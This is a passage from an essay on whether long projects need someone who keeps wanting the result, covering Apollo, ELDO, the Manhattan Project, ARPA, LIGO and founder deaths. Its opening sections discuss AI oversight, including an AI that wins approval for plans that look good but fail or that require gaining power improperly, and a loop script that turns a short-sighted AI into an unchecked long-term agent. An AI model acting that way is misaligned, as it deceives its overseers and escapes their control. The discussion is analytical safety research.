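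When her checking fails, the consequences may still be milder than a takeover. Carlsmith notes that if the AI can win approval for plans that don't work, it will produce plans that look good but don't work, which is different from producing plans to seize power. But he adds that if she can't tell which plans are legal and ethical, she may approve one whose own goal requires gaining power improperly.

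He also considers four reasons for remaining pessimistic, and finds them all fair:

- The work that matters most for AI safety may be too hard for people to check. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's favored example is nanotechnology that its builders can steer.
- Developers may not be able to build an AI that has only short-term goals, because they lack enough control over what their AIs come to want.
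- Someone could fairly easily turn a short-sighted AI into a dangerous long-term one. A short program that kept asking the AI for the next step, and carried out every answer without a person checking, might be enough.
- AIs with long-term goals may simply work better, so that the developers who build them win.

Process supervision and MONA are meant to address the second reason by training an AI on approval of its steps, not on their eventual results. The third reason is also a problem for Greenblatt's example, because the arrangement's safety depends on the manager, and her job is the easiest part to automate.

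### One goal-holder after another

A tunnel authority might have three directors in ten years, each of whom wants the tunnel while in office, so something has to carry the goal from one director to the next. If directors stay two years on average, the post changes hands about five times during a ten-year project. If each new director has a 90 percent chance of adopting the original purpose, it has a 59 percent chance of surviving all five handoffs. Raising the chance at each handoff to 99 percent would raise the overall chance to 95 percent. These probabilities are invented, but they show why an arrangement that works for one succession may not work for five. A board that remembers what the tunnel is for and replaces directors who forget could correct some of the failures. The board would then hold the lasting goal, although its own members change too.

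Carlsmith suggests in a footnote that the short-sighted AI in his example may be best thought of as a succession of distinct agents, each concerned only with a very short time. But every director of the tunnel except the last has a goal horizon longer than her tenure. A director who leaves in year four still has to make choices for the sake of an opening in year ten. If developers replaced the directors with a series of AIs and gave each one the finished tunnel as its goal, each would care about things that happen after its own work ended. Whether they would count as having beyond-episode goals depends on how the developers trained them, but dividing a long project among many short-lived AIs would not by itself make any of them short-sighted. So of the three possibilities, succession does the least to answer the worry about scheming, even if it is how most human projects work.

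### Where the two sides disagree

The disagreement between these writers and those who think that someone must keep wanting the result comes down to five points.

1. *Whether procedures can carry a goal.* Soares's argument suggests that rules will run out when something happens that nobody planned for. Simon's account suggests that the rules will at least direct the problem to an office that can settle it.

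2. *What is lost when the goal-holder leaves.* Records can preserve much of what a departing person knew, as Rickover's did, but they may not replace the authority or determination that kept the project going.

3. *Whether people can cut the work into pieces.* Drexler thinks that most large tasks already have a structure that makes this possible, and Ngo thinks that many need one mind to hold the whole. They could both be right about different work. A tunnel's ventilation has a specification that an engineer can meet without seeing the rest, while an essay or a new theory may not.

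4. *Whether human staff are short-sighted at all.* Greenblatt's employee is imaginary, and actual employees, like the ventilation engineer, may care about a good deal beyond their contracts. The loyalty that Simon thought good administrators cultivate may be part of the reason that companies succeed.

5. *Whether developers will build AI this way.* Carlsmith thinks that a good deal of useful safety research needs only short tasks, such as finding bugs in code or proposing brief experiments. But he expects strong incentives to build AI with longer goals, because people have long-term aims that they want help with. Even training an AI to be harmless involves the distant future, since developers want it to refuse to help with a bomb that won't go off for ten years. One reviewer of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* observed that people could in principle keep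 humans in the loop despite the economic pressure. In a later essay, Carlsmith says that the aim should be AI that follows instructions safely and that, if possible, has long-term goals only where its instructions imply them. For an AI with instructions to finish a ten-year tunnel, that exception could cover most of what it does.

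## Who held the goal in engineering megaprojects

If a project's directors keep changing, its procedures might keep it working toward the same goal. So might an *integrator*, the person or office responsible for making the separately built parts work together. The large rocket and weapons projects of the twentieth century offer a rough test of both possibilities, because historians know a good deal about who stayed, who left and which rules they worked under.

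### A determined leader with few procedures

Apollo, the American Moon landing program, took many of its management methods from the US Air Force's ballistic missile program, which began with plenty of determination and little procedure. General Bernard Schriever took command of that program in August 1954 and ran it from a vacant church near Los Angeles airport. According to *The Secret of Apollo*, by the historian Stephen Johnson, Schriever found that he would need 38 approvals or concurrences to develop test facilities. He and an ally in the Air Force won President Eisenhower's support, and from November 1955 he needed only one committee's approval of one plan a year.

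Schriever's staff carried out research, design, manufacturing and training in parallel, a method he called concurrency. Temporary teams formed for a task and dissolved when it was done. This was fast, but it left few records. Engineers at Ramo-Wooldridge, the firm Schriever hired to direct the technical work, often talked contractors into design changes without issuing formal instructions. Air Force officials negotiating the contracts found that the official record did not match what the contractors were doing, and no existing or planned funding could cover the overruns. Investigators concluded in June 1956 that nearly everyone had been "more interested in getting his work done fast than in observing regulations". In tests that year and the next, the Atlas missile failed alarmingly often.

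The missile program therefore had someone with a lasting goal, money, authority and the president's backing, and at first that was not enough. New rockets often explode whoever manages them, so the failures can't all be blamed on Schriever's informality. But his organization had to answer its critics, and it did so by adding procedures. Engineers wanted more testing and tighter control over changes, managers insisted that every proposed change state its cost and effect on the schedule, and the combination became known as systems management.

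### How Apollo controlled its parts

Apollo was much larger. Johnson cautiously gives the usual figures of 300,000 people working for 20,000 contractors and 200 universities in 80 countries. Most worked for private companies, whose employees outnumbered NASA's own staff by roughly ten to one in the mid-1960s. According to Landis, in *50 Years After the Eagle Landed*, the program was late and over budget almost from the beginning. Its final cost was $25.4 billion, not adjusted for inflation.

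In September 1963 NASA hired George Mueller to run manned spaceflight. Lichtgarn's review, also titled *The Secret of Apollo*, describes how Mueller placed dozens of Air Force managers in NASA under General Samuel Phillips, who had run the Minuteman missile program. The office Phillips built was Apollo's integrator, and American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept* describes it as having central authority over design, purchasing, testing, manufacturing, training and operations.

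Its main tool was *configuration management*, which means keeping an exact, agreed description of a machine and controlling every departure from it. The process worked roughly as follows:

1. Engineers and managers agreed on a baseline, a set of drawings and specifications that defined the vehicle at that date. Separate documents defined each interface, the boundary where one group's part met another's.
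2. Anyone who wanted to change the baseline had to propose the change in writing, with its technical reason, cost and effect on the schedule.
3. A panel of people from the affected groups considered what else the change might disturb. Larger changes went to a Configuration Control Board.
4. If the board approved, staff updated the drawings, the contracts and the documents of every group that the change touched.
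5. Inspectors checked that the finished hardware matched the updated description.

NASA started from the premise that any change is undesirable, because it voids test and flight experience and may have effects far beyond those that engineers first identify. By the later count of George Low, who managed the spacecraft and chaired its control board, the board met 90 times between June 1967 and July 1969, considered 1,697 changes and approved 1,341, or 79 percent.

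Design reviews provided a second check at fixed points. In a preliminary design review, engineers compared the concept with the requirements. In a critical design review, they went through the detailed drawings before manufacturing began. An inspection of the first finished article followed, then a flight readiness review shortly before launch. A group that had drifted from the plan would have to show its work to people who depended on that work.

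Schedules were a third place where the goal was recorded. In PERT, a method from the Navy's Polaris missile program that NASA also used, engineers estimated an optimistic, a likely and a pessimistic duration for each job, and the likely one counted four times as much as each of the others. If an engine might take 16, 19 or 28 months, its expected time is (16 + 4 × 19 + 28) / 6, or 20 months. Suppose the structure takes 26 months and testing the two together takes another 6, so the vehicle is ready after 32 months. If the engine slips by five months, the vehicle is still on time because the structure takes longer. If the engine slips by eight, the vehicle is two months late. Managers could therefore see which delays threatened the landing without relying on anyone's sense of urgency.

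These procedures come close to Simon's account of how an organization steers, and they have the same limit. A board that learns a safer hatch will delay the launch by two months still has to decide whether the delay is worth it.

### Who stayed with Apollo

Nobody held Apollo's top political or administrative job from start to finish. President Kennedy set the goal in May 1961 and died in November 1963. Lyndon Johnson, who had recommended the Moon landing as vice president, succeeded him and kept funding it. James Webb led NASA from early 1961 but left in October 1968, nine months before the landing. Brainerd Holmes, who ran NASA's crewed spaceflight office, resigned in 1963 and was replaced by George Mueller.

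There was much more continuity one or two levels down. Wernher von Braun led the center that developed the rockets, and Robert Gilruth led the one responsible for the spacecraft and astronauts. Both were in charge before Kennedy's speech and still in charge at the landing. Maxime Faget, who directed spacecraft engineering, had joined Gilruth's group in 1958. Low led a study of a Moon landing before Kennedy committed the country to one, and was managing the spacecraft eight years later. Mueller and Phillips arrived partway through and stayed until the landing.

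These people also changed the plan when it was failing. Soon after Mueller arrived, two engineers on the headquarters staff put the chance of landing by the end of the decade at about one in ten. He responded by ordering that the Saturn V, the Moon rocket, fly with all its stages live on its first flight. Von Braun's engineers had intended to test the stages one at a time. The sixth Saturn V to fly took Neil Armstrong to the Moon. In August 1968, when the lunar lander was running late, Low proposed sending the next crew around the Moon without it. Gilruth, von Braun and Phillips quickly agreed. Webb, who was abroad, was alarmed at first but gave way. Apollo 8 flew that December.

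No procedure required Mueller to skip the separate tests or Low to change a mission's destination. Procedures did help, since a schedule showed Mueller that he was late and Low needed to know exactly which hardware was ready. Apollo therefore gives little support to the idea that procedures alone can keep a project on course. It also doesn't prove that procedures would have failed without these people, because there was no second Apollo without them for comparison. The turnover at the top is more informative, since it shows that a nine-year project can outlast its most prominent sponsor.

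Apollo's goal was unusually easy to hand over. Kennedy had said publicly that the country should land a man on the Moon and return him safely before the end of the 1960s, so a new administrator could learn the goal in a sentence and anyone could check whether NASA had achieved it. ROOM's *Apollo program development plan* describes the program's plan, a 17-section document from January 1965 that only a small number of senior people received. Hundreds of thousands of contributors knew the goal without knowing how the whole program would reach it.

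### ELDO and the Europa rocket

The European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) resembled Apollo but lacked an effective integrator. It began in the early 1960s, when Britain offered its abandoned Blue Streak missile as the first stage of a European rocket called Europa. France built the second stage. Germany built the third, Italy built a test satellite, and Belgium and the Netherlands handled ground control and telemetry (radio data from the rocket), according to Badenoch's *Europa 2 as collection of national projects*.

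ELDO's central staff, the Secretariat, could not sign contracts or direct the engineering, and the member governments gave it minimal access to the data it needed to fit the stages together. Johnson reports that the governments all hoped to learn from their neighbors while protecting their own technology, and that Britain also wanted to recover its investment and join the Common Market. A country could reach these goals, at least in part, even if Europa never put a satellite in orbit.

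Tests of the British stage, alone or under dummy upper stages, mostly went well between 1964 and 1966. ELDO then made six flights with live upper stages between August 1967 and November 1971, and all six failed. Johnson attributes all but one of the multistage failures to interface problems. For example, electrical systems on the British and French stages interfered with each other at separation. When the Germans and Italians first joined their parts of the rocket, the connecting rings had different diameters. Badenoch writes in *Europe goes up with a bang* that engineers installed units in the German stage that they did not understand and took no responsibility for.

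The Spectator (1970), a British magazine, gave a simpler explanation, blaming the failures on the French second stage. That fits the two flights of 1967 better than the later ones, when the third stage and then the protective nose covering failed. The two explanations also overlap, because a stage that doesn't ignite when the stage below it separates may be faulty itself or may have received the wrong signal.

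ELDO shows that wanting the end result is not enough without the power to pursue it, since its Secretariat tried to integrate the rocket and could not. It is weaker evidence that a project needs people with lasting goals, because ELDO also lacked good procedures and Apollo's money, and we can't tell which lack mattered most. Johnson thinks ELDO adopted American management methods only haphazardly and had too little authority to consistently apply the ones it did adopt.

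The later European programs are suggestive for the same reason. NASA (2013) credits the successful satellites of a sister body, the European Space Research Organisation, to practices it borrowed from the Americans. When engineers from NASA's Goddard center began working with the Europeans, the American project manager wrote a first letter asking for work on the interface between satellite and launcher to start at once. Europe's governments then replaced both organizations with the European Space Agency, whose Ariane rocket flew successfully in December 1979. According to daviddarling.info, Ariane's first stage grew out of an unbuilt successor to Europa. But France badly wanted a launcher that did not depend on the United States, paid most of Ariane's cost, and managed the work through its own space agency. Ariane therefore gained better procedures, an integrator with authority and a committed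 sponsor at about the same time.

Good arrangements can also decay. European Sources Online's *‘The Europa syndrome’* blames the loss of an Ariane 5 in December 2002 on layers of delegated responsibility. A Swedish firm working for a German manufacturer had built the nozzle that failed. The manufacturer was working for a French propulsion company, which took its orders from a fourth firm. The specifications came from two space agencies and an industrial architect.

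### The Manhattan Project

Unlike Apollo's workers, who knew they were trying to reach the Moon, most people who worked on the atomic bomb did not know they were building one. At its peak in 1944 the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people, many of them constructing or operating plants to produce uranium and plutonium. General Leslie Groves compartmentalized information for security. He administered the project with a staff of three, according to Johnson, and made the major decisions with a small committee. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where the scientists designing the weapon knew its purpose.

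Groves and Oppenheimer both stayed until the bomb was ready, and the work changed course while they were in charge. In the spring of 1944, tests showed that a gun-type design would not work with plutonium. Los Alamos turned to a more difficult design that compressed the plutonium with explosives, and replaced its university-style departments with divisions organized around the weapon. The people who changed course had to know what the weapon was for, but the tens of thousands of people producing uranium and plutonium did not.

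In his talk *Los Alamos from Below*, Richard Feynman, who worked there as a young physicist, recalled a group of young Army technicians who ran calculations on punched-card machines. Nobody had told them what the numbers meant, and the work went slowly. Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the project to them. They became excited, invented better methods and worked at night without supervision. After taking nine months to finish three problems, they finished nine in three months.

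This is an anecdote, told decades later by a man who enjoyed a good story. He gives a rate nine times higher, but he also says that the group learned to run two or three problems through the machines at once, so motivation cannot explain the whole gain. Still, the technicians might not have looked for such methods if they had not known why the work mattered.

Another anecdote from the project suggests the opposite. Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer in charge of the Manhattan District, noticed that young women operating uranium-separation machines at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were getting more output from them than scientists with doctorates. He proposed a production race, and the women won. Nichols thought that the scientists kept stopping to investigate small movements of the dials, while the women had learned to follow instructions. If both stories are accurate, knowing the purpose helped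 in work that depended on invention but may have been of little use in work that depended on steady attention.

The Manhattan Project is good evidence that most contributors need not share or even know a project's goal. It can't show whether a goal can survive a series of leaders, because Groves led it from September 1942 through the first test, less than three years later. The project also kept its goal after one of the main reasons for it had gone. Many of the scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb, but most kept working after Germany's defeat had become certain. A rare exception was the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left in late 1944 on learning that Germany had no serious bomb program.

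### Ordinary megaprojects

Apollo and the Manhattan Project are famous successes, so as evidence they share the weakness of Schon's list of champions. Homer (2006), in *The lens and the mirror*, adds the Hoover Dam, which Frank Crowe finished two years early, and argues that success takes both leadership and good processes. He also cites, as failures, the nuclear power plants that American utilities announced or started and then canceled, which were almost as numerous as those operating, despite heavy reliance on formal processes. But he doesn't say who led the canceled plants, and utilities had other reasons to cancel, such as slowing demand for electricity and high interest rates.

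Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has tried to replace such examples with statistics. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), he and two colleagues compared the actual cost of 258 transport projects, adjusted for inflation, with the estimates made when governments decided to build them. Nine out of ten cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 28 percent, with 45 percent for railways, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads. Estimates had not become more accurate in seventy years. In a later book written with Dan Gardner, *How Big Things Get Done*, he reports that only 8.5 percent of projects in a much larger collection met both their budget and their schedule, and only 0.5 percent also delivered the promised benefits.

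These figures put Apollo in perspective, but they don't test whether projects need someone with a lasting goal. The researchers collected costs and did not record who stayed on each project. They needed a final cost for each of the 258 projects, so they could include only finished ones. A tunnel that cost 34 percent more than promised was still completed.

Flyvbjerg attributes overruns to planners who are too optimistic and promoters who deliberately understate costs to win approval, since governments choose the projects that look best on paper. This explanation also has little to do with goals fading. A promoter who understates costs may want the tunnel more than anyone else does, so strong commitment to the result can cause some of the overruns.

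### Weapons programs and short tenure

The most direct evidence on tenure comes from the US Department of Defense, where officials responsible for long programs change jobs often. Nextgov's *Official* (2009) reports testimony from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. Since 1987, the undersecretaries in charge of buying weapons had stayed an average of 20 months. Programs often took 10 to 15 years to go from start to production, and at that rate a 12-year program would have about seven undersecretaries.

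The managers of individual programs stay somewhat longer. GAO's *Best Practices* (2005) found that they generally left within three or four years, although Congress had passed a law in 1990 partly to lengthen their tenure. According to Acquisition Talk's *The problem of program manager tenure in DoD* (2023), former undersecretary Ellen Lord later told the Senate that the services had rotated some managers well before the four years that the rules then required. The same article estimates that an officer who enters the field in the eighth year of service and spends about 1,000 hours a year on the actual work needs until the eighteenth year to reach 10,000 hours and become proficient, two years before becoming eligible to retire.

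Like Rickover, GAO connected short tenure mainly to accountability. At the successful companies GAO visited, such as Toyota and Siemens, managers had to stay until the product was finished. But GAO chose these companies partly for their reputations. The companies also deliberately kept development short, and a new Toyota sedan takes less time to develop than a stealth fighter, so it was much easier for them to keep one manager throughout.

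GAO thought that managers' working conditions mattered more than how long they stayed. The department starts more programs than it can afford, so each one has to compete for money every year. This gives managers reason to promise too much, hide bad news and put off tests that might reveal problems. Only 13 percent of the program managers GAO surveyed said they had formal authority over changes to their program's requirements, and managers named unstable requirements and funding as their biggest obstacles. Under these conditions, a manager who stayed for twelve years might spend that time defending the budget.

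GAO's *Defense Acquisition Workforce* (2018) reported that the cost of major defense programs was $484 billion above first expectations and the average delay was 31 months. In June 2026, GAO found that major programs were taking more than twelve years to deliver. However, GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* found that 21 percent of the major programs in the Defense Department's 2008 portfolio were stable and on track. These programs had realistic plans, disciplined managers and support from senior leaders, but they were also newer, smaller and quicker to develop, so they would probably have gone better than the rest under almost anyone.

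None of this evidence isolates the effect of a manager's departure. A better study would compare similar programs whose managers left at different times because of fixed military rotations, which don't depend on how well a program is going. Short tenure can't be ruinous in every setting, since ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, rotates its managers on purpose. For weapons, the Pentagon is now trying to strengthen the office above the manager. Soldier Systems Daily's *Acquisition Reform Means a Focus on Warfighter Success* (2026) reports that in November 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a "single accountable official" for each portfolio of weapons. GAO had urged the Pentagon in 2009 to create a single point of accountability. The new posts will help only if their holders stay long enough to answer for their decisions, or if their successors accept responsibility for them.

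## Who holds the goal in laboratories and large research collaborations

In most university laboratories, one person is responsible for the work and stays to see how it turns out, which is the arrangement the Pentagon is trying to create. This person is the *principal investigator*, the scientist who leads the laboratory or grant. A doctoral student may stay for five or six years and a postdoc, a researcher with a recent doctorate and a temporary contract, for two or three, while the investigator may stay for thirty.

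The investigator usually chooses the problems, applies for the grants, hires people, and decides when to publish a result or give up on an experiment. Students and postdocs make most of the decisions at the bench, such as how to build the apparatus and what to check when it fails. This division is a matter of custom and can shift during an experiment.

Rainer Weiss, who later shared a Nobel Prize for the detection of gravitational waves, described carrying on an experiment after its leader lost interest in *Rainer Weiss*, a 2000 interview with Cohen for Caltech's archives. In the 1950s he worked as a technician for the MIT physicist Jerrold Zacharias, who hoped to make a better atomic clock by launching cesium atoms upward and observing them as they rose and fell. Zacharias was busy with military committees, and Weiss was soon running the experiment. When they detected no atoms, they drilled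 through the ceiling and extended the apparatus until it was three stories high. Zacharias lost interest and turned to science education, but Weiss kept going and found that the beam contained no slow atoms because faster ones hit them from behind. Zacharias accepted the finding, but it was never published because he didn't believe in publishing failed experiments.

Zacharias, who was in charge, kept the decision about publishing, but the temporary worker pursued the problem longer than he did. A long tenure doesn't guarantee that an investigator will stay interested in any one project.

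Short-term staff also affect what an investigator can aim for. Weiss aimed for a large gravitational-wave observatory partly because his students needed theses. In the 1970s he had a student working on a detector that was too small to detect anything in space, and other MIT faculty saw little value in a thesis about its sensitivity. Weiss concluded that he could keep students only with a detector good enough to do science, which would have to be far larger. He asked the National Science Foundation (NSF) to pay for a study of what that would cost.

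### Four directors at ARPA

ARPA's computing office had four directors in its first decade, and it still built the ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew. The idea came from J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who became the office's first director in 1962 and left for IBM in July 1964. Ivan Sutherland succeeded him, and Robert Taylor took over in 1966. According to Technics History's *ARPANET Part 1* (2019), the office only funded the network under Taylor. Lawrence Roberts followed Taylor. The ARPANET began running in 1969.

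Licklider's aim reached the others in several ways. In April 1963 he set it out in *Memorandum For Members and Affiliates of the Intergalactic Computer Network* (Licklider 1963), addressed to researchers who would still be at their universities after he left the office. The office's directors chose their own replacements, according to Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, so each could pick someone who shared his interests. The office's funding also prepared a future director, Roberts, who was a researcher at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory when Sutherland gave him a contract for work on networking in 1965.

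Taylor also had his own reason to want a network. *Planning the ARPANET*, from History of Computer Communications, recounts that he needed access to three different computers and had a separate terminal for each. He knew Licklider's phrase "Intergalactic Network" and built on it, but he could have seen the problem without it, and a goal is easier to hand over when the next person runs into the same difficulty.

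Some useful knowledge was not passed on in the handoffs. The engineer Paul Baran had already worked out how a network could send messages in small blocks. Licklider had come across Baran's work, probably in an Air Force study group. In Pelkey's *Interview of Joseph Carl Robnett (J.C.R.) Licklider* (2016), recorded in 1988, Licklider said he hadn't realized until very late that others in the ARPA network group didn't know about it.

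It isn't clear who would have objected if Sutherland or Taylor had dropped the idea. The office's original task was to extend research on computerized air defense to other kinds of military command, and *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003) reports that Licklider emphasized time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. A director could have spent the whole budget on time-sharing and still done his job. AT&T, the telephone company, couldn't be counted on to defend the idea either, since it had shown no interest when Licklider invited it to take part. The goal therefore depended on each director's choice of successor. Three successful handoffs are weak evidence of how reliable that method is.

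Successors can also keep a goal but discard the plan for reaching it. The physicist Barry Barish, who designed an experiment for the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant accelerator in Texas, told Cohen that a new group took over the project and rejected much of the original design as too shaky. The estimated cost doubled almost immediately, and Barish called this "a hand-off problem". Congress canceled the collider in 1993. Barish blamed the handoff, mistakes by the collider's managers, and a lack of support from the White House.

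### Elected leaders at ATLAS

ATLAS is one of the two large general-purpose detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator at CERN near Geneva. UMass Amherst's *Stéphane Willocq Officially Assumes Role as Spokesperson of CERN ATLAS Program* describes the spokesperson as the "de facto primary investigator" for about 6,000 scientists. The collaboration elects its spokesperson for a two-year term. An ordinary laboratory could not change its head that often without changing its research.

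The leaders stay longer than their terms suggest. Andreas Hoecker, Willocq's predecessor, served two terms as deputy and then two as spokesperson, eight years in all. His deputy Manuella Vincter served for six years. When Willocq took over, the coordinators for technical matters, resources and upgrades all stayed on, according to ATLAS Collaboration's *Steering ATLAS forward with new management*. The upgrades need this continuity because the work of preparing the detector for a more intense version of the collider has spanned several management teams.

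The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina observed particle physicists at CERN and compared them with molecular biologists in *Epistemic Cultures* (1999). In the biology laboratories, individual researchers had their own projects and a leader whose name stood for the group. In the physics collaborations, credit and responsibility belonged largely to the experiment as a whole, and papers listed hundreds of authors alphabetically. This suggests that a collaboration can hold a goal that no single member is in charge of. Because her method was close observation, she could describe how the physicists coordinated but not test whether they would have managed without long-serving leaders.

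Peter Jenni, a founder of the ATLAS collaboration, led it from the early 1990s through design and construction, when it most needed a long-serving leader. Fabiola Gianotti succeeded him in 2009 and served until 2013. When she took over, the detector already existed, and its design had determined most of what the collaboration could study. The short terms since then are therefore good evidence that a collaboration can run and improve a detector without a long-serving leader, but weak evidence that it can create a detector without one.

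If ATLAS drifted from its goal, it would be easy to notice. ATLAS Collaboration's *ATLAS management begins new term* (2023) reports 182 member institutions, and each has its own people and money invested in the detector. A second detector, CMS, looks for many of the same particles, so physicists can compare the two sets of results. Barish said that planners of the Super Collider had wanted two experiments so that one could check the other.

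### What Weiss and Barish each gave LIGO

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) has two detectors, in Louisiana and Washington State. Each splits a laser beam, sends the halves down two long perpendicular arms, and compares them when they return, because a passing gravitational wave slightly changes the lengths of the arms. MIT News' *Professor Emeritus Rainer Weiss, influential physicist who forged new paths* traces the design to an exercise Weiss devised for an MIT class about fifty years ago. Weiss was still working on LIGO when it made its first detection in 2015.

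Weiss wanted the project throughout, but he wasn't its only source, and someone else might eventually have built a detector. He told Cohen that two physicists in Moscow had published the idea before he thought of it. The NSF gave him no money to continue his prototype, and a German group that had reviewed his proposal did most of the early development. He considered his main contribution to be an analysis of the noise in such a detector, which showed that the method was practical.

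Weiss also had allies at the NSF. Richard Isaacson, who took over its gravity program in the 1970s, inherited several unfunded proposals, and his predecessor told him to look at Weiss's. Isaacson had done theoretical work on gravitational waves, and he won the support of Marcel Bardon, the head of physics. Bardon put a sympathetic theorist on the NSF's advisory committee to help the project through. By 1983, when Weiss presented a plan with Kip Thorne and Ronald Drever of Caltech for two sites at a cost of about $70 million, the NSF officials who controlled the funding also wanted LIGO.

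The three scientists then led the project together and had to agree on every major decision. Weiss recalled that Drever would agree to something one day and reopen it the next morning. Weiss gave up detector design work he wanted to do and resolved to "do whatever was necessary to keep the project going". In 1986, when a skeptical physicist pressed for an outside review, Weiss organized it and told the reviewers that LIGO would not survive unless they recommended a single director. They did, and Rochus Vogt of Caltech took the post in 1987.

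Vogt's 1989 proposal won approval from the NSF and, in 1992, from Congress. But LIGO failed a technical review in 1992 and a management review in 1993, and the NSF held back the construction money. It dismissed Vogt in January 1994. Barish replaced him and concluded that the project had "stood still" for five years. The design still used gas lasers, although every other gravitational-wave project had chosen solid-state ones. When he asked for current costs, the staff gave him the 1989 proposal; everything else was in people's heads and private file cabinets.

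LIGO stalled while Weiss, the person who had wanted it longest, was still there. He spoke to Vogt about every two days and saw that the money wasn't being spent, but he had no authority over him. Weiss eventually told Vogt that it was time to leave. The reviewers and the NSF had the power to force a change.

Barish supplied much of what was missing:

- He brought in laser experts from Hannover, Adelaide and Stanford and changed the lasers.
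- He replaced much of the hand-built electronics that steadied the mirrors with digital controls, which computers could adjust.
- He ran construction as a strict hierarchy, as one would for a bridge, and set up a more flexible research laboratory alongside it.
- In 1997 he created the LIGO Scientific Collaboration, which opened the project to other universities. Each member group said what it would do, and every six months the collaboration compared this with what the group had done.

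Some long-serving staff believed that only people who had been around LIGO for years could make its prototype work, because it involved so much "magic." Barish thought this meant the design was unsound. He would rather have let some staff go, but he kept them until he had extracted what they knew. He later called keeping some of them too long his biggest mistake. The staff's long tenure had preserved the knowledge, but in a form that nobody else could use.

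Barish hadn't sought the job of directing LIGO. He was happy doing other research, and he spent a month investigating whether LIGO could succeed. He accepted because he couldn't prove that it would fail. He directed it until 2005 and was still working on it in December 2019, when he told CERN Courier that LIGO had been through five NSF directors (*Success in scientific management*, 2020). He took on the goal when he took the post, as a successor can, though he had always liked the subject.

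Both accounts come from participants who had reasons to see things as they did. Barish was judging a project he would soon be praised for rescuing, and Weiss admits that Thorne remembers parts of the story differently. The failed reviews and the NSF's decision to replace the director are stronger evidence that the work had gone wrong.

### Gorenstein's program

The mathematicians who classified the finite simple groups set out to list all of them and prove the list complete. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. A finite simple group has a limited number of operations and doesn't break down into smaller groups, much as a prime number doesn't break down into smaller factors. Nobody could withhold money from these mathematicians or replace one who lost interest.

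Mathematicians had been working on separate parts of the classification of finite simple groups since the 1950s. At a series of seminars in Chicago in 1972, Daniel Gorenstein proposed combining these into one program, which Ronan says in *The Classification* had 16 steps. Gorenstein couldn't give anyone orders, and the magazine *Plus* compares him to a coach. Mathematicians had their own reasons to take part, because they could prove and publish each step as a theorem and get credit for it. They could also improve on the plan, as Michael Aschbacher did when he began finding shortcuts past many of the steps in the mid-1970s. By about 1980, most experts believed that the list of finite simple groups was complete.

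A published plan suits a goal like this one. Every contributor could see what remained and whether a proof covered a given case. But Gorenstein also worked on the program from its announcement until it seemed finished, organizing and encouraging the others, so the classification doesn't show that the plan alone would have been enough.

The weakness of having nobody in charge became clear after mathematicians thought the proof was finished. In *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Aschbacher dates the end of the proof to the summer of 1980, when at least a thousand pages were still unpublished. One important case, the "quasithin" groups, rested on a long, unpublished manuscript by Geoffrey Mason that turned out to be incomplete. Solomon's *A brief history of the classification of the finite simple groups* (2001) still listed it as an unpublished typescript. Aschbacher and Stephen Smith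 published a full proof of that case in 2004, in two volumes totaling more than 1,200 pages.

Specialists could find the gap, but nobody was responsible for closing it. Some of the pressure to do so came from outside. In *Afterword to the article "A brief history of the classification of the finite simple groups"* (Solomon 2018), Ronald Solomon, who had supplied the last piece in 1980, recalls that the number theorist Serge Lang phoned him soon after Solomon's 2001 article appeared. Lang scolded him for what he had written about the likely publication of Aschbacher and Smith's proof.

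## What happens when the person in charge leaves or dies

Gorenstein stayed with the classification until it seemed finished, so his case doesn't show whether the work could have continued without him. Projects whose leaders left partway are also hard to interpret, because leaders usually leave for reasons connected with the work. The NSF dismissed Vogt because LIGO had stalled, and a founder may leave because the company is doing so well that a larger one buys it. Simply comparing projects that lost their leaders with projects that kept them wouldn't separate the effects of a departure from its causes.

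Unexpected deaths largely avoid this problem. A heart attack doesn't depend on whether a tunnel is behind schedule, so which projects lose their leaders this way is mostly chance. Economists call this a natural experiment, because events divide the subjects into groups much as an experimenter would.

### How a matched comparison works

Chance doesn't make the two groups exactly alike. Becker and Hvide (2015), in *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?*, studied Norwegian companies and found that the founders who died had been 50 on average when they started their firms, while the others had been 42. Older founders may run different kinds of firms, so the researchers built a comparison group in four steps:

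1. They estimated how likely each founder was to die during the study, using age, education, wealth, industry and other facts from the time the firm began.
2. For each firm whose founder died, they found one that had started in the same year and whose founder had nearly the same estimated chance of dying but lived.
3. They gave the comparison firm the same "year of death" as its partner, so that both had a before and an after.
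4. They subtracted the change in the comparison firms from the change in the firms that lost their founders.

Suppose the founders of 100 firms die and 60 of the firms are still active three years later. If 75 of 100 comparison firms are active, 25 of the 40 closures would probably have happened anyway, and the deaths account for the other 15.

Matching can only account for facts in the records. For example, a founder might have had a long illness that hurt the firm well before the death. Researchers can check for this by testing whether the two groups were doing equally well in the years before the death, as they were in Norway.

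### Founders who died

Becker and Hvide studied 16,127 companies that started between 1999 and 2007, had one majority owner, and had at least one employee in the first year. In 205 of them, that owner had died by the end of 2010. After the death, the share of these firms still active was about 16 percentage points lower than in the comparison group. Among firms that had been active the year before the death, the difference was 23 points. Sales were about 51 percent lower and assets 59 percent lower, counting closed firms as having none. Twenty percent of the firms that lost a founder went bankrupt before 2010, against 10 percent of the others.

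The gap was about the same three to five years after the death as in the first two years, though the researchers had expected a dip during the upheaval and then a recovery.

Most of these firms were tiny, with about four employees at the start. A founder who died may have been a quarter of the workforce and the only person who knew the customers. A founder's death had no clear effect on the largest fifth of the firms, which had more than eight employees, and a weaker effect on firms more than seven years old. The study is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to a ten-year tunnel project with a staff of thousands.

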